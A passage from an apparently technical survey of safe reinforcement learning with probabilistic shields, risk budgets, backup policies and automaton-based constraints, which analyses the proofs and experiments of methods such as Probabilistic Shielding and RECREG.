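| 1 | 5% | 26.33% | 2.63% |
| 2 | 2.63% | 18.15% | 0.91% |
| 3 | 0.91% | 9.05% | 0 |

In the first row, 0.1 × 26.33% + 0.9 × 2.63% = 5%. The agent assigns most of the risk to the case where the machine overheats, because going fast carries no immediate risk before the first overheating. If the machine overheats on step 1, the agent has a budget of 26.33% with 9 steps left. Going fast again leads to a violation with probability 0.1, which uses 10 percentage points and leaves a budget of 18.15% if no violation occurs. When the budget is down to 9.05%, it no longer covers a fast step, which needs at least 10%, but the agent can still go fast with probability 0.905.

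The safety proof shows by induction on $n$ that, from state $s$ with budget $b$, the probability of a violation within $n$ steps is at most $b$. For $n = 0$, this probability is 0 in a safe state, and in an unsafe state the budget is already 100%. For $n + 1$ steps, the probability is the average, over the next states $s'$, of the probability of a violation within $n$ steps from $s'$. By the induction hypothesis, each of these probabilities is at most $\alpha(s')$, the budget at $s'$, and the average of these budgets is at most $b$. Since the run starts with a budget of $\epsilon$, the violation probability never exceeds the limit. The proof doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned, so it covers every episode of training.

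The agent also never gets stuck, because it can always take the safest action and declare $\alpha = \beta$. When an upper bound replaces the exact $\beta$, this works only if the bound passes the test for optimistic value iteration, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require the bound to pass it.

The shield does not exclude any safe policy either. The agent can follow any policy that respects the limit by declaring, for each next state, that policy's violation probability from there. These numbers average to the policy's current violation probability, and none is below the minimum, so the shield accepts them. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy inside the shield is therefore the best of all safe policies. If $\beta$ is only a close upper bound, its return approaches the optimum as the bound improves, provided some policy has a violation probability strictly below the limit.

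Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that some memoryless, deterministic policy is optimal inside the shield. This matters in practice because standard learning algorithms search for memoryless policies. In the original environment, the same policy may depend on the history, because the budget summarises the past, and may choose actions at random, because the agent chooses a distribution over actions inside the shield. They use the same kind of budget in the robust shield for unknown environments, but with the worst case over the plausible probabilities instead of the average.

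### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding* makes every policy safe and still allows every safe policy. Heck and colleagues proved this impossible for shields that receive only the run so far and the proposed choice of action. In *Probabilistic Shielding*, before the next state is drawn at random, the agent also declares how it will divide its risk.

In the two-state example with a limit of 50%, the agent must declare two budgets whose average is at most 50%. If it declares 100% and 0%, it may take the dangerous action in the first state but not in the second. If it declares 50% for each, it may take the dangerous action with probability 0.5 in both. The shield rejects a declaration of 100% for both. In the proof, a safe and an unsafe policy were indistinguishable once the run had reached the first state. With declared budgets, they differ one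 step earlier, because the unsafe policy needs a declaration that the shield rejects.

Each declaration whose budgets add up to 100% corresponds to a saturated shield for this example. The agent in effect chooses its own saturated shield and can change it between episodes as it learns which choices lead to more reward.

However, unlike the shields of Heck and colleagues, this one cannot simply be attached to a finished policy, because a policy trained without budgets does not output any. One would first have to compute the policy's violation probability from every state it can reach, or retrain it inside the shield.

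### Learning with a larger action space

Declaring budgets makes the learning problem harder. In a grid with four actions and four possible next cells, the agent has to output four budgets as well as a distribution over actions. If an action could lead to 1,000 states, the agent would have to output 1,000 budgets. The state also includes the current budget, which is a continuous number, so a table with one entry per state is no longer enough, and the agent has to learn how valuable each state is at different budgets.

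Hamel-De le Court and colleagues simplified the agent's choice of distribution. For given budgets, the inequality cuts the set of all distributions along a straight boundary, and each corner of the permitted part mixes at most two actions. Every other permitted distribution is a mixture of corners, so the agent only needs to choose among the corners. The number of corners varies by state, but a neural network has a fixed number of outputs, so they let the network output a pair of actions and map each pair to a permitted mixture. With four actions, there are 16 pairs.

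They tested the shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, on six tasks:

| Task | Violation | Risk limit | States | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | using the fast setting more than 20 times in 40 steps | 0.1% | 462 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb grid 1 | touching a bomb | 5% | 81 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb grid 2 | touching a bomb | 5% | 900 | 100,000 |
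| Bridge crossing 1 and 2 | falling into lava | 1% | 400 each | 200,000 each |
| Pacman | meeting the ghost | 1% | over 100,000, without the coins | 500,000 |

The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training in every task. In the colour bomb and bridge tasks, its reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. It learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, except in the bridge tasks, where it was much slower. There, an agent that ignores the lava can head straight for the goal, while a safe agent has to find the bridge or a way around.

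Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also compared the shield with two standard methods for limiting expected cost. PPO-Lagrangian penalises violations and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each policy update so that the cost should stay within the limit. Both seemed to learn the constraint but earned much less reward than the shielded agent. With the limit relaxed to 50%, CPO found the best policy in the first colour bomb grid and in media streaming, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment.

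The comparison is somewhat unfair because the shield received the true transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, while the other two methods had to learn about danger by encountering it. It still shows how valuable this information is when available.

### A simpler budget rule

Goodall and colleagues describe a rule that needs no declarations. (Goodall and Belardinelli use an even simpler scheme in *RECREG*, with separate limits for each step that add up to at most $\epsilon$.) The budget again starts at $\epsilon$. The shield permits action $a$ if $r(s,a) \le b$ and otherwise replaces it with the safest action. After the move to $s'$, the new budget is

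$$b' = \beta(s') + \big(b - r(s,a)\big).$$

The first part is the risk the agent can no longer avoid in $s'$, and the second is what the agent left unused when it chose $a$.

The expected next budget equals the current one:

$$\mathbb{E}[b'] = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s') + b - r(s,a) = b,$$

because the sum is $r(s,a)$ by definition. This also holds when the shield replaces the action. The budget is never below $\beta(s)$, which is the risk of the safest action, so the unused part cannot become negative.

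To prove the limit on the total risk, we freeze the budget at the first violation. Its value is then at least 1, because $\beta = 1$ in an unsafe state, and in runs without a violation it is at least 0. The average over all runs is still $\epsilon$ after any number of steps, so at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of runs can contain a violation. The tutorial resets the budget to 0 after a violation, which is harmless, but the proof has to use the value before the reset.

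In the three-state example with a limit of 0.2, the first risky action has $r = 0.19$ and leaves 0.01 unused. If no violation occurs, the next budget is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, so the shield blocks a second risky action, which needs 0.19. If the agent takes the careful action first, the budget stays at 0.2 and the risky action is available in the second state. The agent can therefore take one risky action but not two, which the delta-shield could not achieve.

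This rule is a special case of *Probabilistic Shielding* in which every next state gets its minimum risk plus the same unused amount. The agent cannot save budget in one branch to use more in another, which can lower its reward. For the machine with a 5% limit, the budget is still 5% after the first overheating, but a fast step needs 10%, so the agent can never use its budget. Its reward is 6.51, the same as with a limit of zero. If the designer applies the rule to distributions instead of single actions, the agent can go fast once with probability 0.5, which raises the reward to 6.96. With freely declared budgets, the reward is 7.35.

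The difference can be far larger. In the second version of the tutorial's branching example, where a violation on the common branch earns 1,000, the best policy under a 50% limit has an expected reward of 500.4. The simple rule blocks the violating action on both branches because that action needs a budget of 100%, so the expected reward drops to 0.9.

Some designers may want this restriction. The unused part of the budget can only shrink during a run, so at any point before a violation, the remaining risk is at most the unavoidable risk from that point plus the unused budget at the start. The agent therefore cannot choose to make a violation certain on a rare branch and compensate by being careful elsewhere, although the plain limit on the whole run would allow it.

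*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a rule of the same form for limits on discounted expected cost. The agent assigns a separate budget to each action, and the rule distributes that budget over the possible next states. In the paper's introductory example, the cost limit is 0.5 and the best safe policy picks each of two actions with probability 0.5. A classical shield would block one of these actions. A method that only tracks the cost already incurred in the run would also fail, because one possible run exceeds the limit on its own.

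The agent in *ProSh* needs one budget per action, regardless of the number of next states, and it can use a learned estimate of the minimum cost instead of known transition probabilities. The expected cost can then exceed the limit by an amount that depends on the estimate's error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the method preserves the best policy only when the environment is deterministic. In that case each action has a single possible next state, so the budget does not have to be divided among several.

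## Step-by-step risk limits with a learned backup policy

An agent that declares a budget for every possible next state can use its whole risk limit, but it has more to learn. In RECREG, a simpler method by Goodall and Belardinelli, the designer fixes a risk limit for each step. Whenever the task policy proposes an action whose risk exceeds this limit, a backup policy acts instead. The backup policy is trained only to avoid violations, and the agent can learn it alongside the task.

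### Recovery RL

The closest predecessor is *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020). Its task policy maximises reward without accounting for safety. A learned safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after each action. If the estimate for a proposed action is above a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead and tries to bring the agent back to safer states.

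The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded data that include deliberate violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected such data by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. They measured the ratio of successes to violations on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. It did much worse without the recorded data. Thananjeyan and colleagues did not prove a limit on violations, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened.

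RECREG keeps the two policies but measures risk differently. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the combined policy, including the task policy's later actions. Suppose the agent can take an optional action with a 4% risk at each of two successive steps, and the threshold is 5%. If the task policy will take the second action, an accurate undiscounted critic estimates the risk of the first at 7.8%, so Recovery RL rejects it. RECREG assumes that the backup policy takes over after the current action, so it estimates the risk of each action at 4%, below the threshold.

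Goodall and Belardinelli argue that their test avoids unnecessary interventions because it allows any action after which the backup policy could still keep the run safe. However, the risks of successive allowed actions can add up, so RECREG also has to limit their sum.

### One step of the algorithm

RECREG works on the product MDP and needs the automaton and a list of step limits $\epsilon_0, \epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \ldots$ as input. At step $t$, in product state $s$:

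1. The task policy proposes an action $a$.
2. The shield computes or estimates $r_b(s,a)$, the probability of a violation if the agent takes $a$ now and follows the backup policy from then on.
3. If $r_b(s,a) < \epsilon_t$, the agent takes $a$. Otherwise it takes an action that the backup policy chooses.
4. The agent uses the result to update what it has learned about the task and, unless it knows the transition probabilities, about safety.

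This is the test from the previous section, with the backup policy's actual risk in place of the minimum violation probability $\beta$. The two values are equal once the backup policy is as safe as possible. A less safe backup policy makes $r_b$ larger, so the shield rejects more actions.

### Training the backup policy

The backup policy must avoid late violations as well as early ones, so ordinary discounting is unsuitable. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, proposed to discount only at some steps. They consider LTL requirements that a run meets if it visits the accepting states of an automaton infinitely often. The agent earns 1 for each visit, and a reward at step $i$ has the weight

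$$\Gamma_i = \prod_{t=0}^{i-1} \gamma(q_t), \qquad \gamma(q) = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } q \text{ is accepting} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The time between visits therefore does not reduce the value. In their example, action A always leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every two steps. Action B leads with probability $\alpha$ to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise the run fails. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, ordinary discounting values A at 5.3 and B at 6, so the agent picks the action that fails 40% of the time. Eventual discounting values A at 10 and B at 6, so the agent picks A.

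For general LTL requirements, Voloshin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's probability of success is within $2 \ln(1/\gamma)\, O$ of the best possible, where $O$ bounds the expected number of accepting visits in failed runs. In RECREG, accepting states are instead violations, each step there costs 1, and the agent minimises the total cost. A run that enters a violating state never leaves, so every violating run costs $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, whether the violation happens at step 5 or step 5,000. All other runs cost 0 and never visit an accepting state, so the error term is zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected cost is exactly 100 times the violation probability, so minimising one minimises the other.

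The agent learns these costs in a table with an entry for each pair of product state and action. The entries have to start at zero because the update equation can have many solutions, and only the smallest is correct. The overheating machine that runs forever is one example with many solutions. Goodall and Belardinelli assume in their convergence proof that the entries start at zero. They also write that the solution is unique, which is wrong for that machine, but starting at zero is enough for the agent to find the correct one.

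### Do the step limits add up?

For an episode of $T$ steps, the designer can set every limit to $\epsilon/T$. For endless runs, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2},$$

which adds up to exactly $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first limits are 0.0608, 0.0152 and 0.0068.

By their Theorem 1, if the step limits add up to at most $\epsilon$ and the backup policy's violation probability from every initial state is below $\epsilon$, then the shielded agent's violation probability is at most $\epsilon$, whatever the task policy proposes.

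The proof has two cases. If the task policy never acts, the backup policy controls the whole run and the risk is below $\epsilon$. If the task policy acts for the last time at step $t$, the remaining risk is below $\epsilon_t$, and the proof bounds the risk of the earlier steps by $\epsilon_0 + \cdots + \epsilon_{t-1}$. Both cases give at most $\epsilon$. However, the same policy can produce both kinds of run, because chance can decide whether the task policy gets to act before a violation, so the probabilities of violation in the two cases add.

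To count correctly, one can sort the violating runs by the last step before the violation at which the task policy acted:

- **Never.** The backup policy chose every action, so these runs have a total probability of at most $b_0$, the backup policy's violation probability from the start.
- **At step $t$.** The shield had checked that the risk was below $\epsilon_t$ if only the backup policy acted afterwards, so these runs have a total probability of at most $\epsilon_t$.

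Every violating run belongs to exactly one group, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le b_0 + \sum_t \epsilon_t.$$

Under the conditions of Theorem 1, each of the two terms can be close to $\epsilon$, so the argument supports a limit of $2\epsilon$, not $\epsilon$.

A two-step counterexample, which is not in the paper, shows that the theorem itself is false as stated. Let $\epsilon = 0.1$, with the limits from the series above. At the start, every action causes a violation with probability 0.099 and otherwise leads to a second state. The second state has a safe action and a risky one that causes a violation with probability 0.015, and the run ends after either action. The backup policy picks the safe action there, so its violation probability is 0.099 and both conditions hold.

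At step 0, every action has a risk of 0.099, which is above the limit of 0.0608, so the backup policy acts. If no violation occurs, the task policy proposes the risky action at step 1. Its risk of 0.015 is below the limit of 0.0152, so the shield permits it. The total violation probability is

$$0.099 + 0.901 \times 0.015 \approx 0.1125,$$

which exceeds 0.1. Other limits can make the excess much larger. With limits of 0.0001 and 0.0999, and risks just below 0.1 at both steps, the total is almost 0.19.

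The repair is to require

$$b_0 + \sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon.$$

In the counterexample, this leaves only 0.001 for all the step limits together, and the shield would reject the risky action. If the backup policy's initial risk is zero, the theorem is correct as printed.

In their tutorial, Goodall and colleagues give the same condition on the sum for a shield that replaces each rejected action with one *within* the step limit. The condition is sufficient if such an action always exists, because the probability of a violation at the next step then never exceeds $\epsilon_t$. No such action exists at the start of the counterexample.

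Even the repaired theorem needs a backup policy that stays fixed during a run. RECREG's learning modes update this policy after every step, and an update could raise the risk of a run that the shield has already approved. Freezing the backup policy until the end of each episode would solve this problem.

### Step limits in practice

The test compares all of the future risk with the limit for a single step, which can be very restrictive. Suppose a 40-step run has an unavoidable 1% risk at its last step, and the overall limit of 4% is split equally between the steps. Each step limit is then 0.1%, but every action has a future risk of at least 1%, so the backup policy controls the whole run. For the machine that may overheat once, step limits that add up to 5% give a reward of only 6.51, the same as the simpler budget rule from the previous section.

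Goodall and Belardinelli call equal step limits typically too conservative and describe a different rule for their experiments. The agent has a budget that starts at $\epsilon$, and the shield compares $r_b(s,a)$ with the current budget. After each action, they subtract only the immediate risk and adjust the rest for the fact that the run has survived. If $p$ is the probability of a violation at the very next step, this amounts to

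$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \frac{\epsilon_t - p}{1 - p}.$$

Theorem 1 does not cover this rule, since the successive budgets can add up to far more than $\epsilon$. The rule can fail badly when an action causes a violation only after a delay. Suppose a robot can repeatedly take a shortcut along a ledge, with a 4.9% chance of slipping each time, and hits the ground one step after it slips. The immediate risk of the shortcut is zero, so a budget of 5% stays at 5% and the shield permits the shortcut every time. After 20 shortcuts, the probability of a fall is 63%. The previous section's rule with the unused amount does not have this weakness.

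### Learning from rejected actions

The task policy also has to learn which actions the shield will reject. Recovery RL therefore records the result of the recovery action as if the proposed action had caused it. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the agent rarely completed its task without this relabelling. Goodall and Belardinelli object that an agent may still get stuck on unsafe actions with high rewards if the shield wrongly permitted them early in training.

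RECREG sets the value of a rejected action to zero. The update for the task table is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if the shield permits } a \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If no reward is negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so the agent prefers permitted actions. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that repeated updates converge to a unique table, which gives the best return among policies that use only permitted actions.

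The proof treats the set of permitted actions as fixed, so if the limits change from step to step, the state would have to include the step number or the current budget. The update also assigns a value of zero to any state in which the shield rejects every action, even if the backup policy would take the agent safely through that state and large rewards follow. The agent may therefore avoid such states more than it should.

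Media streaming, one of the paper's own environments, breaks the assumption about rewards. Its fast setting has a reward of −1, so a rejected action with a value of zero looks better than a permitted fast step. The agent may keep proposing the slow setting and rely on the backup policy to override it, which could still work well. Adding 1 to every reward would satisfy the assumption without changing which policy is best, as long as all episodes have the same length.

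### Three modes

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains $r_b$. The speeds in the table are for four of the test environments.

| Mode | How it checks an action | When the guarantee applies | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | from known transition probabilities, computed in advance | from the first episode | 2,000–2,600 |
| Model-based | from estimated transition probabilities, at every step | after enough visits to every state-action pair, with a confidence error | 250–1,300 by exact calculation; 27–90 by simulating 10,000 runs |
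| Model-free | from a learned table of risks | only in the limit of endless learning | 2,000–2,600 |

The exact mode does not require the rewards to be known. The other two modes also assume a known number of steps $H^*$ within which every excessive risk becomes apparent. In the experiments, $H^*$ was between 2 and 20.

The model-based mode needs the very large number of visits given by the bound in the section on unknown environments. When the shield simulates runs of the learned model instead of calculating exactly, the proof also requires $(2/\epsilon'^2)\ln(2/\delta)$ simulated runs for each check, where $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error. With the published settings of $\epsilon' = 0.0005$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, that is about 79 million runs, but the published number of runs is 8,124. For that number, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 2.5 percentage points, which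 is more than the whole 1% limit in several of the tasks. The proof therefore does not cover the model-based results.

The model-free mode learns a separate table for each number of steps ahead:

$$Q^{(i)}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{C(s'),\; Q^{(i+1)}(s', a_b(s'))\big\}\Big]$$

Here $C(s')$ is 1 if $s'$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $a_b(s')$ is the backup policy's action. The recursion ends after $H^*$ steps, so $Q^{(0)}$ is the probability of a violation within $H^*$ steps. The shield only has to look up this number and compare it with the limit.

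Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the task table converges in all three modes if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A working shield interferes with this condition because the agent does not carry out the actions the shield rejects. If early data make a harmless action look dangerous, only the backup policy's exploration can correct the mistake.

Learning the backup policy online also means learning from violations. *SEVI* (2026), a method for physical robots, avoids exploratory recovery actions because the robot would be close to failure when it tried them. It trains its recovery policy on recorded data and keeps the policy close to the corrective actions that people demonstrated. The recovery policy takes over if the estimated risk of an action is too high or the critic has too little data to evaluate it.

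### Penalties and Lagrangian methods

The main alternative to a shield is to make safety part of what the agent maximises. A penalty learner subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. A Lagrangian method adjusts $\lambda$ during training to solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; \big[V_\pi - \lambda\,(C_\pi - d)\big],$$

where $C_\pi$ is the expected cost and $d$ is its limit. It raises $\lambda$ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

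The 10-step machine shows why both can miss the limit. Suppose the run continues after a violation, and the cost is 1 for a run with a violation and 0 otherwise. With 7 steps left, taking the risk gains 16 units of reward per violation. If the penalty is slightly below 16, the best policy takes this risk, and its violation probability is 5.2%. If the penalty is slightly above 16, the probability drops to 2.8%. No fixed penalty gives a deterministic learner exactly 5%. A Lagrangian method can keep moving the penalty back and forth across 16, so the final policy may be on either side of the limit.

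Penalty learners and Lagrangian methods do not check an action before the agent takes it, so neither limits violations during training. A penalty learner converges to the best trade-off between reward and violations for its chosen penalty, but that trade-off may not meet the limit on violation probability. A Lagrangian method tries to keep the expected cost within a limit. This is equivalent to limiting the violation probability only if the cost counts just the first violation, without discounting.

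Penalty and Lagrangian methods also need careful tuning. Thananjeyan and colleagues found them relatively sensitive to $\lambda$ on a task in which a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling others. Goodall and Belardinelli added an extra signal meant to help the learner anticipate violations, but it made their penalty learner fall back on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

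### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) also runs an automaton alongside the environment, but its automaton describes goals as well as safety rules. The automaton gives the agent its current subgoals and a safety score, which is positive while the agent obeys the current rule and negative when the agent breaks it. The agent learns to predict the lowest score it will receive in the rest of the run, then picks the highest-value action among those whose predicted lowest score is above a limit, normally zero.

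The method guarantees nothing during learning, when the agent also explores at random. For finite environments, Manganaris and colleagues prove that the learned values converge, and conclude that the final policy never breaks the rule if such a policy exists. This conclusion does not follow when the environment is random, because the constraint applies to the *expected* lowest score. Suppose the score is +1 for obeying the rule and −1 for breaking it. If a run breaks the rule with probability $v$, the expected lowest score is $1 - 2v$, so a limit of zero permits any $v$ below 50%. To enforce a 1% risk limit, the designer would have to set the score limit to 0.98.

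With this method, a simulated quadcopter reached a goal while avoiding a forbidden region in 95% of test episodes, compared with 15% and 2.5% for two earlier automaton-based learners. Replacing the lowest score with an ordinary sum of costs reduced the average success rate on tasks with safety rules from 75% to 5%. An episode counted as a failure if the agent either missed the goal or broke a safety rule, so these rates do not give the probability of a violation.

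### The tabular experiments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on nine tasks in five types of environment, with 10 random seeds each:

| Environment | Requirement | States | Steps | Required safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | never let the buffer run empty | 20 | 40 | 96% |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | stay out of the lava | 400 | 400 | 95% and 99% |
| Colour bomb 1, two rules | avoid bombs, or stay one more step after entering one | 81 | 100 | 95% |
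| Colour bomb 2, three rules | the same two rules, or visit a medic for two steps within 10 steps of touching a bomb | 225 | 250 | 99% |
| MiniPacman | avoid the ghost | 8,124 | 100 | 99% |

The baselines included a penalty learner (QL-λ), PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and logically constrained RL (LCRL), which rewards the agent for satisfying an LTL formula. The experiments also compared the exact mode with *Probabilistic Shielding* on four of the tasks. The table gives the average return and the share of episodes without a violation for those four tasks. Shares below the required level are in bold.

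| Learner | Media streaming (96%) | Bridge crossing (95%) | Colour bomb 2, medic rule (99%) | MiniPacman (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact | −21.4, **95.1%** | 1.00, 100% | 26.3, 99.7% | 1.00, 99.7% |
| *Probabilistic Shielding* | −26.0, 99.0% | 0.93, 97.8% | 19.0, **98.5%** | 0.97, 99.3% |
| RECREG, model-based | −22.9, 98.5% | 1.00, 99.8% | 23.2, 99.6% | 0.06, **98.4%** |
| RECREG, model-free | −21.7, 96.1% | 1.00, 99.8% | 26.5, **97.9%** | 0.91, **89.4%** |
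| QL-λ | −22.3, 97.5% | 1.00, 99.8% | 22.4, **94.7%** | 0.93, **88.3%** |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −25.0, 99.0% | 0, 95.9% | 19.1, **96.8%** | 0.98, **89.1%** |
| CPO | −23.2, **95.7%** | 0, 98.2% | 11.3, **97.4%** | 0.49, **97.3%** |
| LCRL | −19.0, **43.8%** | 0.30, **36.8%** | 17.1, **50.4%** | 0.99, **39.6%** |

Goodall and Belardinelli write that both learning modes match the constraint in almost all cases, but in their tables each mode reaches the required level in only five of the nine tasks. For the three colour bomb 2 tasks, the required level is 99% in the tables but 97.5% in the appendix. At 97.5%, the model-free mode succeeds in eight tasks and the model-based mode in six. The penalty learner succeeds in four tasks and PPO-Lagrangian in three, whichever figure is used. TRPO-Lagrangian, a similar method, succeeds in four tasks at 99% and six at 97.5%. The tables don't include Recovery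 RL, although it is the closest baseline.

In MiniPacman, RECREG's results depended heavily on what it knew about the environment. With the true transition probabilities, it almost always collected the food and had a violation in 0.3% of episodes. The model-based mode nearly met the violation limit but hardly ever collected the food. The model-free mode collected the food in most episodes but had a violation in 10.6% of episodes, more than ten times the limit.

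The two shortfalls among the methods with known probabilities are small. The main results cover the last 100 episodes of each of the 10 runs. If these figures do too, each share comes from 1,000 episodes. An agent exactly at its limit would then do as badly as RECREG did in media streaming about 9% of the time, and as badly as *Probabilistic Shielding* did with the medic rule about 8% of the time, so neither result is strong evidence that the limit failed. *Probabilistic Shielding* also has a sound proof, whereas RECREG used a budget rule that its theorem does not cover.

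RECREG earned more reward than *Probabilistic Shielding* in all four tasks, even though the latter excludes no safe policy. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the many budgets that a *Probabilistic Shielding* agent has to choose. But the comparison may be unfair. RECREG learned with tables and used each transition to update every automaton state, a technique that greatly sped up learning in a separate test, while *Probabilistic Shielding* learned with PPO. The published settings also list a single risk limit of 1% for *Probabilistic Shielding*. If it used that limit everywhere, its limit was a quarter of RECREG's in media streaming and a fifth of RECREG's in bridge crossing.

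## What the guarantee depends on

### Wrong labels

The automaton reads labels, so it can report only violations that show up in them. In a game, the program's variables can supply exact labels, but a real submarine would need detectors, which make mistakes.

The automaton can miss a violation only if at least one label is wrong. If each of the $H$ labels in a run is wrong with probability at most $\eta$, the chance of at least one wrong label is at most $H\eta$, because the probability that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Therefore

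$$\Pr(\text{true violation}) \le \Pr(\text{reported violation}) + H\eta.$$

With $\eta = 0.0001$ and 400 steps, the last term is 0.04, which is four times a risk limit of 0.01. A shield that keeps reported violations at 1% therefore guarantees only that true violations stay below 5%.

Many wrong labels make no difference, so the bound is often pessimistic, but it can also be exact. Suppose an enemy hits the submarine once in 4% of runs, and the detector misses every hit. Over 400-step runs, that is one wrong label in 10,000, so the detector is 99.99% accurate, yet the automaton never reports a violation. Training can make such failures more likely, because an agent that maximises reward will take any rewarding risk that does not count towards the limit.

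One wrong label can also have a lasting effect. Under the Seaquest deadline rule, a submarine that picks up a diver at step 0 must surface by step 30. If the detector wrongly reports "surface" at step 30, the automaton starts a new countdown one step later, and the submarine can stay down until step 61. A false "hit" moves the automaton to "violated" for the rest of the run, and the constraint no longer restricts the agent.

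The designer can reserve part of the risk limit for label errors. To reserve half a percentage point, they could check every label in 598 complete runs. If all of them are correct, the chance of any label error in a run is at most 0.5%, with 95% confidence. At 400 steps per run, that means checking 239,200 labels. The result holds only for the policy that produced the runs, since another policy may visit states where the detector makes more errors.

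### The safety abstraction

A shield needs a model of the environment, but the model rarely has to be complete. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the safety abstraction as the minimum of the environment's dynamics needed to guarantee safety. For Pacman, it can leave out the coins. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define it with a map from the full states, which may be infinite in number, to a finite set of abstract states. Their shield receives only the abstract state.

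Leaving a detail out of the abstract state is harmless if the detail has no effect on safety. Two full states with the same abstract state should have the same safety-relevant labels, and from both, each action should lead to each next abstract state with the same probability. The coins can be left out under this condition, but they would have to be included if the ghost sped up once Pacman had eaten half of them.

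Suppose a robot can take a dry corridor, where it falls with probability 1%, or a wet one, where it falls with probability 10%. The abstraction does not distinguish between them, and half of the data come from each, so the estimated risk is 5.5%. A shield with a 6% limit therefore permits one trip. If the wet corridor is shorter, the agent will learn to use it every time, and the true violation probability will be 10%.

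More data would not reveal the mistake. After 20,000 samples, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.2% to 5.8% and contains neither true value. If the designer widened the interval to span 1% to 10%, a robust shield would be safe, but it would also treat a trip through the dry corridor as a 10% risk. The same problem arises if the model is correct at first but the dry corridor later floods.

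Classical shields avoid wrong probabilities by using none, but Goodall and Belardinelli consider them practical only for known environments or simple requirements.

### When the agent cannot observe the full state

A shield also needs the current state of the environment, which the agent often cannot fully observe. For example, a robot's camera often cannot show what is behind a door. The usual model for such problems is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the hidden state. The agent can use its past actions and observations to compute a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

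In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) built shields with a risk limit of zero for POMDPs. Each shield tracks only the belief support, which is the set of states the environment could be in. After each action, the shield updates this set to the states that the action could have led to from the previous set and that could have produced the new observation. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy starting from the resulting set can still avoid every violation.

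Because the limit is zero, the designer needs to know only which transitions can happen. If the requirement is just to avoid bad states, the model may also contain transitions that do not exist. These make the shield more cautious, while a missing transition can make it unsafe. (A sentence in the paper gives this condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is correct.)

Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six grid tasks. Agents that received the belief support but had no shield still made unsafe choices, sometimes even after training. Shielded agents stayed safe and often learned faster. The agents could also keep their performance after training if the shield was phased out.

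Positive limits are harder because the probabilities matter again. Suppose the ghost is behind the left door with probability 99.5% and otherwise behind the right one. A 1% limit permits opening the right door, but it would not if the chances were even, although the belief support would be the same. A shield for positive limits therefore has to work with beliefs, and there are infinitely many of them. Carr and colleagues note that computing an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, even with a complete model. The neural version of RECREG instead trains a network to summarise the history, so the calculation is no longer exact.

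### Imagined runs in a learned world model

Goodall and Belardinelli use this version for environments that the agent observes through images, where a table of states would be far too large. It builds on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a world model. The world model is a neural network that compresses past images and actions into an internal state and predicts how that state will change.

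They add an output that predicts violations. During training, the automaton runs on the real labels and provides the correct answers for this output. The network does not receive the automaton's state, so for the deadline rule it has to learn to track how long a diver has been aboard.

At each step, the task policy proposes an action. The world model then generates 512 imagined runs that start with this action and continue under the backup policy for 30 or 50 steps. If more than 1% of the runs (six or more) contain a predicted violation, the shield has the backup policy act instead. An action with a 2% risk in the world model therefore still passes about 6% of the time.

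The imagined runs measure the risk in the world model. This is close to the real risk only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that when it predicts a violation in 1% of runs, about 1% of the corresponding real runs contain one. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee assumes a sufficiently accurate model. By the error bound for tabular models, keeping the error in the estimated risk below one percentage point over 30 steps would require every predicted next-state distribution to be within about 0.0003 of the true one. No practical test could confirm this for every situation in a video game. The model may also tend to underestimate the risk, because the backup policy learns in the same world model that is later used to check it, and may learn to rely on behaviour that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

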